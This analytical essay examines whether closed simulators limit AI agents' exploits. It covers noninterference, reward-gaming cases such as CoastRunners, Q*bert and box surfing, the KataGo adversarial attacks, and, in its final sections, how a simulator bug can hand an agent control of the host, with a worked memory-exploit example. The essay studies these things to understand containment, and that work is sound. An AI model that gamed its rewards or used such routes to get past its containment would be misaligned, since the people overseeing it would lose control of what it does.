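# Closed simulators and open environments: what limits the exploits an AI agent can find

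## What a closed simulator is and what closing it is said to prevent

A closed simulator is a program that carries out a complete set of rules, such as those of a board game, and in which an AI agent can change nothing outside the program except the results the program is designed to report. A Go program that plays against copies of itself works in something close to a closed simulator. A program with a web browser and a credit card works in an open environment, where its actions can have effects that no available description lists.

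People who write about AI safety often treat this difference as a safety boundary. They argue that an agent that has only ever played Go inside a Go program can exploit only bugs in that program, whereas an agent working in the open world can use causal routes that nobody thought to model. That conclusion is probably right for most Go programs, but the argument depends on several claims about software, physics, what learning algorithms find and what people do with the results. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

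### A Go engine and its parts

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every point next to it, and whoever holds more territory at the end wins. In training, a Go engine is the program that tracks the board, rejects illegal moves and counts the score.

The *agent* chooses the moves, and the *environment*, in this case the engine, responds to them. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing, typically a neural network that turns a position into a probability for each move. The *action interface* is the set of inputs that the environment accepts from the agent. In 19 by 19 Go there are 362 inputs, one for each of the 361 points and one for a pass. The *transition rule* determines which position follows from a given position and move, and the *reward* is the number that training is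 meant to increase.

DeepMind's AlphaZero follows this pattern closely. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes in the board position and outputs move probabilities and an estimate of the final result. The program picks moves for both sides by searching ahead. Under the rules, a finished game scores -1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and its estimates towards the actual results. The developers gave it no knowledge of the game beyond the rules.

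An *affordance* is something that an agent's available actions make possible, whether or not the designer intended it. An *exploit* is a use of an affordance that raises the agent's score in a way the designer did not intend. Suppose an odd sequence of moves crashed the engine, and the training code counted a crash as a win for whoever moved last. Playing that sequence would be an exploit. Winning with a strange new opening would not be an exploit, because the designers wanted wins by legal play.

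### Specification, implementation and host

"The Go engine" can refer to three things. The *specification* is the states, actions and transition rules that the designer meant the simulator to have, and for Go it fits on a page or two. The *implementation* is the program that is supposed to carry out the specification. The *host* is the computer, operating system and network on which the implementation runs. AlphaZero's host included 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips, which Silver and colleagues used to generate games, and 64 newer ones, which they used to train the networks.

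An agent playing Go sends each move as a number between 0 and 361. Under the specification, the number puts a stone on a point. The implementation probably uses it as an index into an array in memory, and on the host it makes transistors switch and current flow. The rules of Go do not mention arrays or currents, so a chain of cause and effect can run through either without appearing in the specification. Such a chain is called an *unmodelled causal path*.

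Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) pointed out that proving a design secure is not enough, because someone must also verify that the code satisfies the design. They particularly wanted checks on interrupts (signals that make a processor break off its current task) and memory maps (tables that decide which program can touch which part of memory), both of which are points where the program interacts with the host.

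### Closure as noninterference

The same paper contains the idea that makes "closed" precise. Goguen and Meseguer wanted to state exactly what it means for one group of computer users to have no influence on another, and they called the property noninterference. Take any sequence of commands *w* from all the users of a system. Now delete every command that came from group G. If a user *u* outside G sees the same output either way, and this holds for every possible *w*, then G does not interfere with *u*:

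view of *u* after *w* = view of *u* after (*w* with G's commands deleted)

To apply this to a simulator, put the agent in the place of G and the rest of the world in the place of *u*. Real machines involve chance, so the comparison has to be between probability distributions. A simulator is closed if, for any two action sequences *a* and *a′*,

P(W | a) = P(W | a′)

where W is the state of everything outside the simulator except its declared outputs. For a Go engine the declared outputs might be the game record, the result and the trained network. The change from deleting commands to comparing two sequences makes no difference here: if every sequence leaves W as the empty sequence would have left it, then all sequences leave W alike.

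The probabilistic version comes from security research. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) credits Gray with first formulating it and informally describes it as the absence of any probabilistic leak from a confidential channel to a public one. In a simulator, the agent's moves take the place of the confidential inputs.

In the formula, P(W | a) has to denote an intervention, the distribution of W when someone *sets* the moves to *a*. Merely observing the moves could reveal a correlation with W even if the moves affect nothing. For example, if the engine seeds its random numbers from the clock, the moves correlate with the time of day, as does the traffic outside the building, so an observer could find a correlation between moves and traffic. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) proves the matching theorem, that a system has probabilistic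 interference exactly when its confidential inputs have a causal effect on its public outputs. On this reading, closure is a causal claim that experiments can test.

Exact equality is too much to ask of a physical machine, if only because different calculations draw slightly different amounts of power. It makes more sense to ask how far from closed a simulator is. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) handles noninterference this way, by taking the worst-case difference in output probabilities over pairs of runs. For a simulator and some outside event E, the corresponding number is

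ε(E) = the largest value, over all *a* and *a′*, of | P(E | a) − P(E | a′) |

A simulator is perfectly closed if ε is zero for every event E. An engine might have a sizeable ε for "the power meter shows a tiny flicker" and an ε of practically zero for "an email leaves the building". Most people who call a simulator closed are thinking of events like the email.

The exception for declared outputs must cover their effects too, so W must leave out whatever happens *because of* those outputs as well as the outputs themselves. Otherwise, a Go professional who read the game record and changed her openings would have broken the closure. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, studied systems in which one part may influence another, but only through named channels. His standard example is an encryption controller, which receives messages in plain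 text on one side and sends them to the network from the other. Information may cross only through the encryption unit or through a bypass that carries the headers. A closed simulator is similar, since the agent's moves may change the world, but only through the game record. Rushby adds in a footnote that what the permitted channels must do is a separate problem. This problem is a big one for simulators, because one of the permitted outputs is often a trained network that somebody plans to use.

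How could anyone show that a simulator is closed? Trying out pairs of sequences is hopeless: with 362 inputs there are roughly 10^512 sequences of 200 moves, legal and illegal together. Goguen and Meseguer later found a way round this, the unwinding theorem, which Rushby restates as three conditions on single steps:

- If two states of the machine look the same to an observer, they give that observer the same outputs.
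- If two states look the same to an observer, they still look the same after the same action.
- An action by anyone who is not allowed to influence the observer leaves the observer's view unchanged.

When all three hold, induction on the length of the sequence gives noninterference for every sequence, however long. This is a practical proof method, but it only proves things about the state machine that somebody wrote down. For the specification of Go, the proof is trivial because the specification contains only a board, so a move has nothing outside the board to affect. A proof for the implementation requires serious code verification, and a proof for the host requires a model of the hardware, which will itself leave things out. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that users can presumably get information in other ways outside the system, which they did not attempt to describe. It is therefore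 true but nearly uninformative to say that Go is closed, whereas saying that a particular Go engine on a particular machine is closed is a substantive claim that could be false.

### Rich domains

Noninterference concerns whether effects cross a boundary, and a related idea is whether people can foresee what an agent will do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives tic-tac-toe as an example of a domain where they can. Even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the person can play perfectly too. According to the entry, this holds only if the agent cannot use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

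A *rich domain*, relative to human intelligence, meets two conditions. Its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and people cannot easily use its known mechanics to set absolute bounds on what can happen or on which goals a strategy could achieve.

Tic-tac-toe, as a mathematical game, meets neither condition. There are at most 3^9, or 19,683, ways to fill in the grid. Go easily meets the search condition. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, a typical position offers around 250 moves, and *Vision Transformers for Computer Go* (2023) gives an estimate of 2.1 × 10^170 legal positions. Checkers falls in between. It has about 10^18 states, but in 2007 researchers proved after months of computation that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. A domain's size alone doesn't determine whether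 it is rich, and the answer can change as computers improve.

Go only partly meets the bounds condition. In a complicated middle game, a person often can't rule out that White has some way to save a group. But even someone with no skill at Go can rule out that a legal sequence of moves in the mathematical game transfers money between bank accounts, because no state of the game includes a bank account. The claim about closed simulators depends on bounds of this second kind, which hold without exception, however well the agent plays.

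An informal ordering of domains from least to most rich is logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet, and the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after logical Go, even though it has only nine squares, because a player at an actual table can distract the opponent, offer a bribe, or change a mark while the opponent looks away. The rules are the same as in logical tic-tac-toe, but they are no longer guaranteed to cover everything a player can do. Nobody has a complete list of the other options, so nobody can put an absolute bound on them.

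This is a sketch, not a measurement, and it misses an important distinction. "Real-world tic-tac-toe" covers both a person sitting at a table and a small program that sends a digit from 1 to 9 down a cable. Both are physical, but only the person can reach for the opponent's pencil. How rich a physical game is depends on the action interface and on what the inputs do to the host.

### Agents outside and inside their environment

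*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, describes a similar contrast using two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he observes only through the screen and acts on only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold a complete model of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy acts in the real world, which contains her and is therefore bigger than any model she can store. She is also made of the same material as everything around her.

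*Embedded Agency* calls agents like Alexei "dualistic". Agents like Emmy are embedded, which means they have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of parts similar to the environment's.

A Go-playing agent fits both descriptions, depending on the level. In the specification it is Alexei, with 362 buttons and a view of the board. On the host it is Emmy, because its network is stored as values in the memory of physical machines connected to the machines that run the game. Calling the agent dualistic is a modelling choice, and a good one as long as no button has an important effect that the function leaves out.

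A dualistic agent can still consider hypotheses about the world behind the game. The standard theoretical model of such an agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in and that no computer could run. Those environments include plain games of Go and games of Go running on a buggy computer inside a larger world. AIXI interacts with its environment only through narrow channels, so restricting an agent's channels does not by itself restrict the hypotheses it can consider.

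### Three claims and three tests

"It can only exploit the simulator's own bugs" could mean any of the following:

- The agent's actions cannot affect anything outside the simulator.
- If a route to the outside existed, the agent would not find it.
- Whatever exploit the agent does find, the consequences are harmless.

The claim that actions cannot get out is about the specification, the implementation and the host, and its exact form is noninterference. If it is true, it holds however intelligent the agent is. The claim that the agent would not find a way out depends on what the agent knows, how it searches and what training rewards, so it can be true of today's Go programs and false of a more capable agent given the same 362 inputs. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, never tried to threaten its opponents, which is some evidence about what such programs look for but no evidence about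 what their actions could reach. The claim of harmlessness depends largely on people. An agent might exploit a scoring bug inside a sealed simulator without doing any damage there, and its developers might then install the resulting policy in a machine that does cause damage.

To keep these apart, it helps to check any proposed exploit for three things, all of which it needs. *Reach* means that some sequence of the agent's available actions can cause the effect. *Discovery* means that the agent's search or reasoning can arrive at that sequence. *Payoff* means that the effect serves what the agent is being optimised for. A Go-playing agent can affect the heat of its processor, since different moves warm the chip differently, but in ordinary training this has no payoff because a warmer chip doesn't help the agent win. Discovery does not require understanding. An evolutionary search for an oscillator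 circuit once produced a radio receiver without any concept of radio. Harmlessness is a separate matter, because it concerns what happens after an exploit has succeeded.

Some policy proposals already depend on the answers to these questions. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes the strictest liability and the heaviest regulation for AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Developers of "narrow" systems, which have a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks, could claim a safe harbour and face only ordinary liability for fault. A superhuman Go player that picks its own moves is intelligent and, in the everyday sense, autonomous, but it is narrow, so it falls outside the strict regime. Aguirre lists AlphaGo among systems that are "capable but narrow and very controllable". His definition of strong autonomy also requires complex actions that matter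 in the real world, so a Go player may count as strong in intelligence alone, and his scheme imposes no training requirements on systems strong in only one property. (MuZero, a later DeepMind game player, counts as strong in generality too and is placed one tier higher.) The exemption is reasonable if a narrow task means narrow effects. But if an agent with a narrow task can still reach the host, the exemption would apply during training, when a game-playing agent tries the widest variety of moves.

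## Exploits that stay inside the simulated world

The claim that an agent in a closed simulator can exploit only the simulator's bugs also assumes that every exploit is a bug, so that a developer who fixed all the bugs would leave the agent nothing to exploit. That assumption is wrong. Inside simulators, agents have exploited at least four kinds of thing:

- errors in the implementation, where the program does something that its specification rules out
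- permitted moves nobody intended, where the program follows its specification and the specification allows something the designer never thought of
- flaws in the score, where the rules work as intended but the score rewards something the designer didn't want
- weaknesses of other agents in the game, where the rules and the score are both fine but another player makes mistakes

Debugging removes only the errors in the implementation. A perfectly coded simulator can still contain all the rest.

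Many of the best-known cases come from two collections of researchers' stories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 stories about evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy the best-scoring candidates with random changes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from across machine learning, many of them about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a reward. The newer collection divides unwanted solutions into those that exploit a flawed reward and those that exploit a badly constrained environment, but it calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment specify the task together.

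### Errors in the implementation

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, built from connected blocks, that moved by twisting their joints in a simulated world. When he tried to evolve swimmers, some got their speed from a mistake in the arithmetic, as Lehman and colleagues recount. A simulator can't follow motion continuously, so it advances in short steps. Sims first used the Euler method, the simplest way of doing this. With a step of length *h*, its basic form is

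new position = old position + *h* × velocity

new velocity = old velocity + *h* × acceleration

Euler's method treats velocity and acceleration as constant throughout each step. They actually change during the step, so each step leaves a small error, which is larger when motion is fast. For example, the total energy of a weight on a frictionless spring should stay constant, but each Euler step multiplies it by 1 + *h*²ω², where *h* is the length of the step in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of oscillations per second. At a thousand steps per second, a weight that bobs once a second gains about 4% in energy every second, while the energy of one that bobs ten times a second grows about fiftyfold every second. Integration errors also built up in Sims's creatures. Those that quickly twitched small body parts gained energy from these errors, and this energy drove them through the water at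 unrealistic speeds.

Sims's jumping creatures benefited from a separate fault in the collision code. If a creature touched the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, an error threw it into the air. Sims fixed both faults, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved simulated soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how long its time steps could be. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. The designers had meant the number of cells to be a feature of the robot's body, but it therefore also affected the accuracy of the physics. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that a robot's lowest cells could pass from above the ground to below it without the program detecting a collision.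 The physics engine then pushed the cells back up, adding energy that the robot had done nothing to produce. By repeating this cycle, the robot vibrated quickly across the floor. In response, Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the robots' minimum size and changed the calculation of the time step.

In both cases a mutation happened to trigger the fault, the score went up, and selection kept the mutation. The same process has found a numerical overflow in a simulated aircraft brake. Agents trained inside learned simulators (neural networks that imitate an environment) have similarly exploited the networks' mistakes.

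Agents have also exploited bugs in commercial games. A team at the University of Freiburg used evolution strategies to train agents on the Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops between platforms while avoiding enemies. Lehman and colleagues describe two bugs that the agents exploited. In the first, which was already known, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. The game awarded points for the enemy's death but did not deduct a life for the agent's, so the agent could repeat this until the run reached its limit of 100,000 frames. In the second, the agent completed the first level in a particular sequence, and the game did not move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the agent collected points by moving around apparently at random. The best known score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million, and the on-screen counter, which only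 goes up to 99,999, rolled over many times.

Nobody could say what caused the second bug. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about it after decades of play. So years of trouble-free use are weak evidence that a program has no exploitable faults.

Reinforcement learning produced similar results in a hide-and-seek game that Baker and colleagues built in the MuJoCo physics engine. The space had walls, as well as boxes and ramps that the hiders and seekers could move and lock. According to Dharna and colleagues, the two teams first developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for, with the hiders barricading themselves in and the seekers using ramps to get over the walls. Later the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, jump on top of the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the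 simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

The ramp trick is clearly an implementation error, since walls are supposed to stop things. Box surfing is harder to classify, because the code applied forces as programmed but had no rule requiring an agent to have something to push against.

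### A gap between two programs

Researchers often turn an existing game into a training environment by writing a wrapper, a program that passes observations and actions between the agent and the game. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a wrapper around the strategy game StarCraft II. Each learning agent in the challenge controls one unit in a small battle.

Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments with a simple reward, the scores rose and training seemed to be going well. When the team watched the battles, they saw that the agents had simply learned to run out of the "field of control". Once the units left that area, the game handed control of them to its built-in AI, which fought quite well and won. The developers changed the boundary logic so the built-in AI could no longer take over.

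The agents issued what the wrapper treated as ordinary movement commands, but in the underlying game those commands changed who controlled the army. The researchers had considered how the commands worked in the wrapper and overlooked their effect in the game. This makes the case more relevant to containment than a glitch in simulated physics, because the agents' inputs had an unplanned effect one layer of software further down, although that layer was still a game. A five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe program went further, winning by choosing squares so distant that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

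### Permitted moves nobody intended

In the earliest version of the hide-and-seek game, the floor was infinite. The hiders always won by using their head start to grab a wall and run backwards away from the seekers, holding the wall in front of them to block the view. The physics engine worked correctly and the reward was for staying hidden, but the designers had not expected the hiders to leave the play area. The designers then enclosed the area and added a penalty for going outside it.

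Batra and colleagues deliberately created a similar loophole by removing a rule from a standard test in which a simulated humanoid learns to walk. The rule ends the attempt if the torso drops below a certain height. They then searched for a wide range of gaits, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that zero contact was impossible. Without the rule, the humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground. A decade earlier, a simulated six-legged robot had done much the same by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows.

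Neither gait is clearly an exploit. Lehman and colleagues list the elbow walk among legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected, and the robot's designers had reason to be pleased with it because they wanted a robot that could cope with broken legs. The same gait would have been a problem for someone who wanted the robot to carry a tray. Whether a permitted move counts as an exploit depends on what the designer wanted, so it can't be determined by inspecting the code.

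### A flaw in the score

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers at OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

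The game's rules and code both worked. As Dharna and colleagues point out, a different arrangement of targets, or a course without a lagoon, would probably have prevented the behaviour, so examining the reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

Go has less room for this kind of exploit, because the score records wins, and developers of Go programs want their programs to win. But there are several ways to count territory at the end of a game, and a difference between two of them led to one of the attacks on KataGo described below.

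### How much the anecdotes can support

The tic-tac-toe program had an effect outside its game, because it crashed the programs it was playing against. In the other cases above, nobody reported an effect outside the simulation. The free energy was a number in memory, the ramp disappeared from a virtual room, and the extra Q\*bert points had no use outside the game. These cases are weak evidence that exploits found in a simulator usually stay there, because of how the researchers collected the stories and the kinds of agents involved.

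Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published what they called a "greatest hits" collection. In the 2026 collection, 16 of the 26 anecdotes are new first-hand accounts, and the rest come from papers, interviews and blog posts. The editors of both collections chose stories that were surprising or instructive. Neither collection records how many training runs produced no exploit, so nobody can use them to estimate how often exploits happen or what share of them stay inside the simulated world. The preference for surprising stories does support the containment claim a little, because an agent breaking out of a physics simulator would have made an excellent story, and somebody would probably have sent it in.

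But researchers caught most of these exploits because a score looked too good or a video looked absurd. An action sequence that corrupted unused memory on the host would affect neither, so they could easily miss it.

The agents were also mostly weak optimisers by current standards: evolutionary searches and small neural networks that started with no knowledge of computers and improved by accident and selection. Such a method can find a fault that a random action triggers and that immediately improves the result, but it is unlikely to find one that requires dozens of exact steps before anything improves. Only one of the cases includes a reported escape. In the others, the agents' actions may have had no route out, or this kind of search may have been unable to find one, and the anecdotes don't show which.

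Dharna and colleagues argue that foundation models, the large networks trained on internet-scale data, still show these failures despite being more capable than earlier systems, and can even "supercharge" them. They left out most tests staged to see whether a model will misbehave and concentrated on surprises that arose during other work. Their examples are therefore more natural, though still not a random sample.

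### Opponents as part of the environment

For the last kind of exploit there is better evidence, because researchers went looking for weaknesses and counted the wins.

Exploiting a weak opponent is often the goal of a game. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that its designers trained partly against hand-made flawed players so that it would learn to profit from bad play. The situation is different when developers try to build a sound player, believe they have succeeded, and then find that a much worse player can beat it almost every time.

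This happened to KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, as AlphaZero did. There was a theoretical reason to expect self-play to produce robust players, since idealised versions of it converge to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by switching to another. The usual measure of how far a player falls short of this is its exploitability:

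exploitability(π) = (the largest value, over all π′, of *u*(π′, π)) − *v*

Here π is the player's policy, *u*(π′, π) is the average result that a challenger using π′ gets against it, and *v* is the result the challenger would get if both sides played perfectly. Exploitability is zero if no challenger can average better than *v*. Nobody can compute the best challenger in Go, but any trained challenger gives a lower bound on exploitability.

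Once KataGo's network is frozen, KataGo is effectively part of its opponent's environment. The opponent moves, the rules update the board, KataGo replies, and the opponent sees the new position. If KataGo always blunders in a certain type of position, that blunder is a regular feature of the environment, just as the faulty collision code was in Sims's world. Unlike the faulty collision code, the blunder comes from the network's judgement of the position, so it would remain even if someone proved that the Go engine follows the rules exactly and that no move affects anything outside the engine.

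Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to find such blunders. These adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any other player. They could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would not just imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began by playing randomly against an early, weak version of KataGo, and the researchers switched it to stronger versions as its win rate rose.

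The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It secured a small corner and scattered stones through the territory that KataGo seemed to control. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. But KataGo's developers had trained it on the Tromp-Taylor rules and set it to use them. Under those rules, the stones stay on the board and the territory around them doesn't count for KataGo, so KataGo lost. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games.

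They then trained a second adversary against the protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large group of stones that formed a closed loop. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes a game in which the adversary begins an encirclement with apparently dead stones at move 74 and completes it over a hundred moves later. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game and often detected the danger only one move before losing the group. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that Go programs evaluate looped groups badly because such groups rarely occur.

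This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays far better than any human. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour even on a powerful home computer. The adversary was otherwise bad at Go, and amateurs could beat it easily.

One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records and used it without help from a computer to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. In one test he gave the bot nine free stones and still won, though a human professional with that head start would almost never lose. The attack did leave the simulation in this case, but it did so through a declared output, the game record, and a person had to carry it out.

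KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and amateurs used it constantly. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. After further training, however, the adversary won 47% of its games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move.

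*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. One was this same training on cyclic positions, in newer networks that had received more than twice as much of it. New cyclic adversaries still beat these networks. Another adversary found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent take two stones, as if it could then take one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position makes the recapture illegal, and a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves that this rule forbids.

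Their second defence alternated for nine rounds between retraining KataGo against the newest adversary and training the adversary again. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The defence did help somewhat, since a separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing budget, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

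The third defence tested whether KataGo's weakness comes from its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had proposed that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local test that fails on large groups. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A cyclic attack beat this program too.

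| Victim | Positions examined per move | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | cyclic | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | cyclic | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | gift | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | cyclic | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | cyclic | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
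| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | cyclic | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | cyclic | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Defended versions of KataGo lost less often to the cyclic attack than the 2022 version had, but the rows don't rank the defences exactly because they involve different adversaries with different amounts of training. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is probably a cause of the weakness, since a program that trains only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge. They did not rule out a more general problem with deep learning. They also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, while continually finding new attacks to train on took a lot. Over their nine rounds, the attacking half used 18 times as much computing as the defending half. A full defence might be possible if that search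 took much less computing.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and later networks could be harder to beat. The attack is still a standard example, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites it when presenting MADRID, a method that searches for game situations in which a given agent fails, without first training an opponent.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) finds the same type of weakness in a very different game, Overcooked, in which two cooks have to work together. An ordinary adversary is useless here because it can ruin the score by refusing to cook, so the method looks for partners that do more than sabotage the game. One policy scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner found this way. The policy had learned to rely on both cooks walking clockwise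 around each other.

Both KataGo papers suggested that training against a varied population of opponents might work better than plain self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of that idea in a two-player fighting game. Agents from two population methods, League and PSRO, were generally harder to exploit than an agent trained in single-player mode. But a newly trained opponent eventually beat the agents from every two-player method in more than half its games, and human players beat them fairly consistently by playing defensively and timing low kicks well. Population training might still do better in Go, where the programs are much stronger relative to people.

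## When an error in the simulator gives control of the program that runs it

Most of the bugs described so far gave agents free energy or free points, but a bug can do much more because a simulator is an ordinary program. Computer security researchers have shown many times that an error in a program can let whoever supplies its inputs control what the program does next. If this happened in a Go engine, the rules of Go would no longer limit what the agent's moves could do. The moves could make the engine do anything the operating system allows it to do, which might include writing files or sending data to other machines.

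### Sane, transitory and weird states

Security researchers call the unplanned computer that an attacker gets from such an error a *weird machine*. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a 2009 talk. People used it loosely for years before *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) defined it precisely.

Dullien starts from the program that the developer meant to write. Because real computers have finite memory, this program can always be described as a finite-state machine, which has a set of states, a starting state, and rules that give the next state and the output for each input. He calls this the intended finite-state machine. For a Go engine, it is the specification. The actual software is an emulator, a program that makes a general-purpose computer imitate the intended machine. The definition needs both machines because identifying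 a flaw requires knowing what a flawless version would have done.

The computer has far more possible states than the intended machine, and they fall into three groups:

- A *sane* state represents a state of the intended machine, such as a Go position with Black to play.
- A *transitory* state occurs partway through an intended step. While an engine removes a captured group one stone at a time, its memory briefly holds a half-removed group. This is harmless if the engine always finishes the removal, whatever input arrives next, and outputs nothing until it has finished.
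- A *weird* state is any other state. Suppose that an engine saves time by keeping a count of the free points around each group, and an error leaves a count that doesn't match the board. The contents of memory then correspond to no position in Go.

Weird states usually come from programming mistakes, although faulty hardware or a damaged copy of the program can also cause them. A program in a weird state often crashes. If it keeps running, the code for placing and removing stones operates on memory contents that its author never considered. Each input still changes memory in a definite way, so whoever chooses the inputs is in effect choosing instructions. The resulting computer is called a weird machine, and its instructions are the program's normal operations applied to weird states.

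Dullien defines an exploit as a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the intended machine. The attacker steers the software into a suitable sane state, triggers the error, and then sends inputs that program the weird machine. This is narrower than exploiting a flawed score, which the CoastRunners boat did without the game ever entering a weird state. For a closed simulator, the property at risk could be noninterference, the requirement that the agent's moves affect nothing outside the simulator.

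Nobody designs a weird machine, so an attacker has to work out what each input does from the program's code and the details of the error. The available instructions are often very awkward to use, and it is hard to know in advance how much the machine can compute.

### A server that stores passwords

Dullien illustrates the theory with a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers. Each pair is a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. If someone sends a pair with a new password, the server stores it. If the password is already in memory, the server prints the matching secret and deletes the pair. If the request is invalid or the memory is full, it prints 0.

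The security property is that nobody can get a secret without knowing or guessing its password. To make this exact, Dullien defines a game. The attacker commits to a strategy, and a defender then picks a random password and secret. The attacker interacts with the server *n*_setup times, the defender stores the pair, and the attacker interacts with the server *n*_exploit more times. The server is secure if, for every strategy,

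P(the server prints the defender's secret) ≤ (*n*_setup + *n*_exploit) / 2^32

Each interaction with the server helps an attacker no more than one guess would. Since 2^32 is about 4.3 billion, one who interacts with the server 10,000 times should succeed in at most one game in about 430,000.

Dullien then gives the attacker an unrealistically strong power. Once per game, the attacker can pause the server at any moment, flip any single bit of its memory except in the seven cells that serve as the processor's registers, and let it continue. Dullien wrote two versions of the server, which implement the same specification but respond very differently to this attack.

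### Why the linked list fails

One 66-line version uses linked lists. It stores each pair in three neighbouring cells, which hold the password, the secret and the address of the next pair. To look up a password, it follows these addresses, so it doesn't have to search all 5,000 slots.

The attacker first stores and withdraws pairs until one of its own sits directly before the defender's pair in memory. The attacker then flips a bit to increase the address that leads to its own pair by one, so the server reads that pair one cell out of step. The server treats the attacker's secret as a password, the address after it as a secret, and the defender's password as an address.

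The attacker knows their own secret, so they send it as a password. The server finds a match, prints the supposed secret and marks the three cells as free. This writes a new address into the last cell, which held the defender's password. The attacker can predict this address, and when they send it as a password, the server prints the defender's secret.

After the flip, the attack took only two requests, and neither involved guessing. Many defences are meant to stop attackers from diverting a program to the wrong instructions. The server ran its own instructions in their normal order throughout, so even a perfect defence of that kind would not have stopped this attack.

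### Why the flat array can be proved safe

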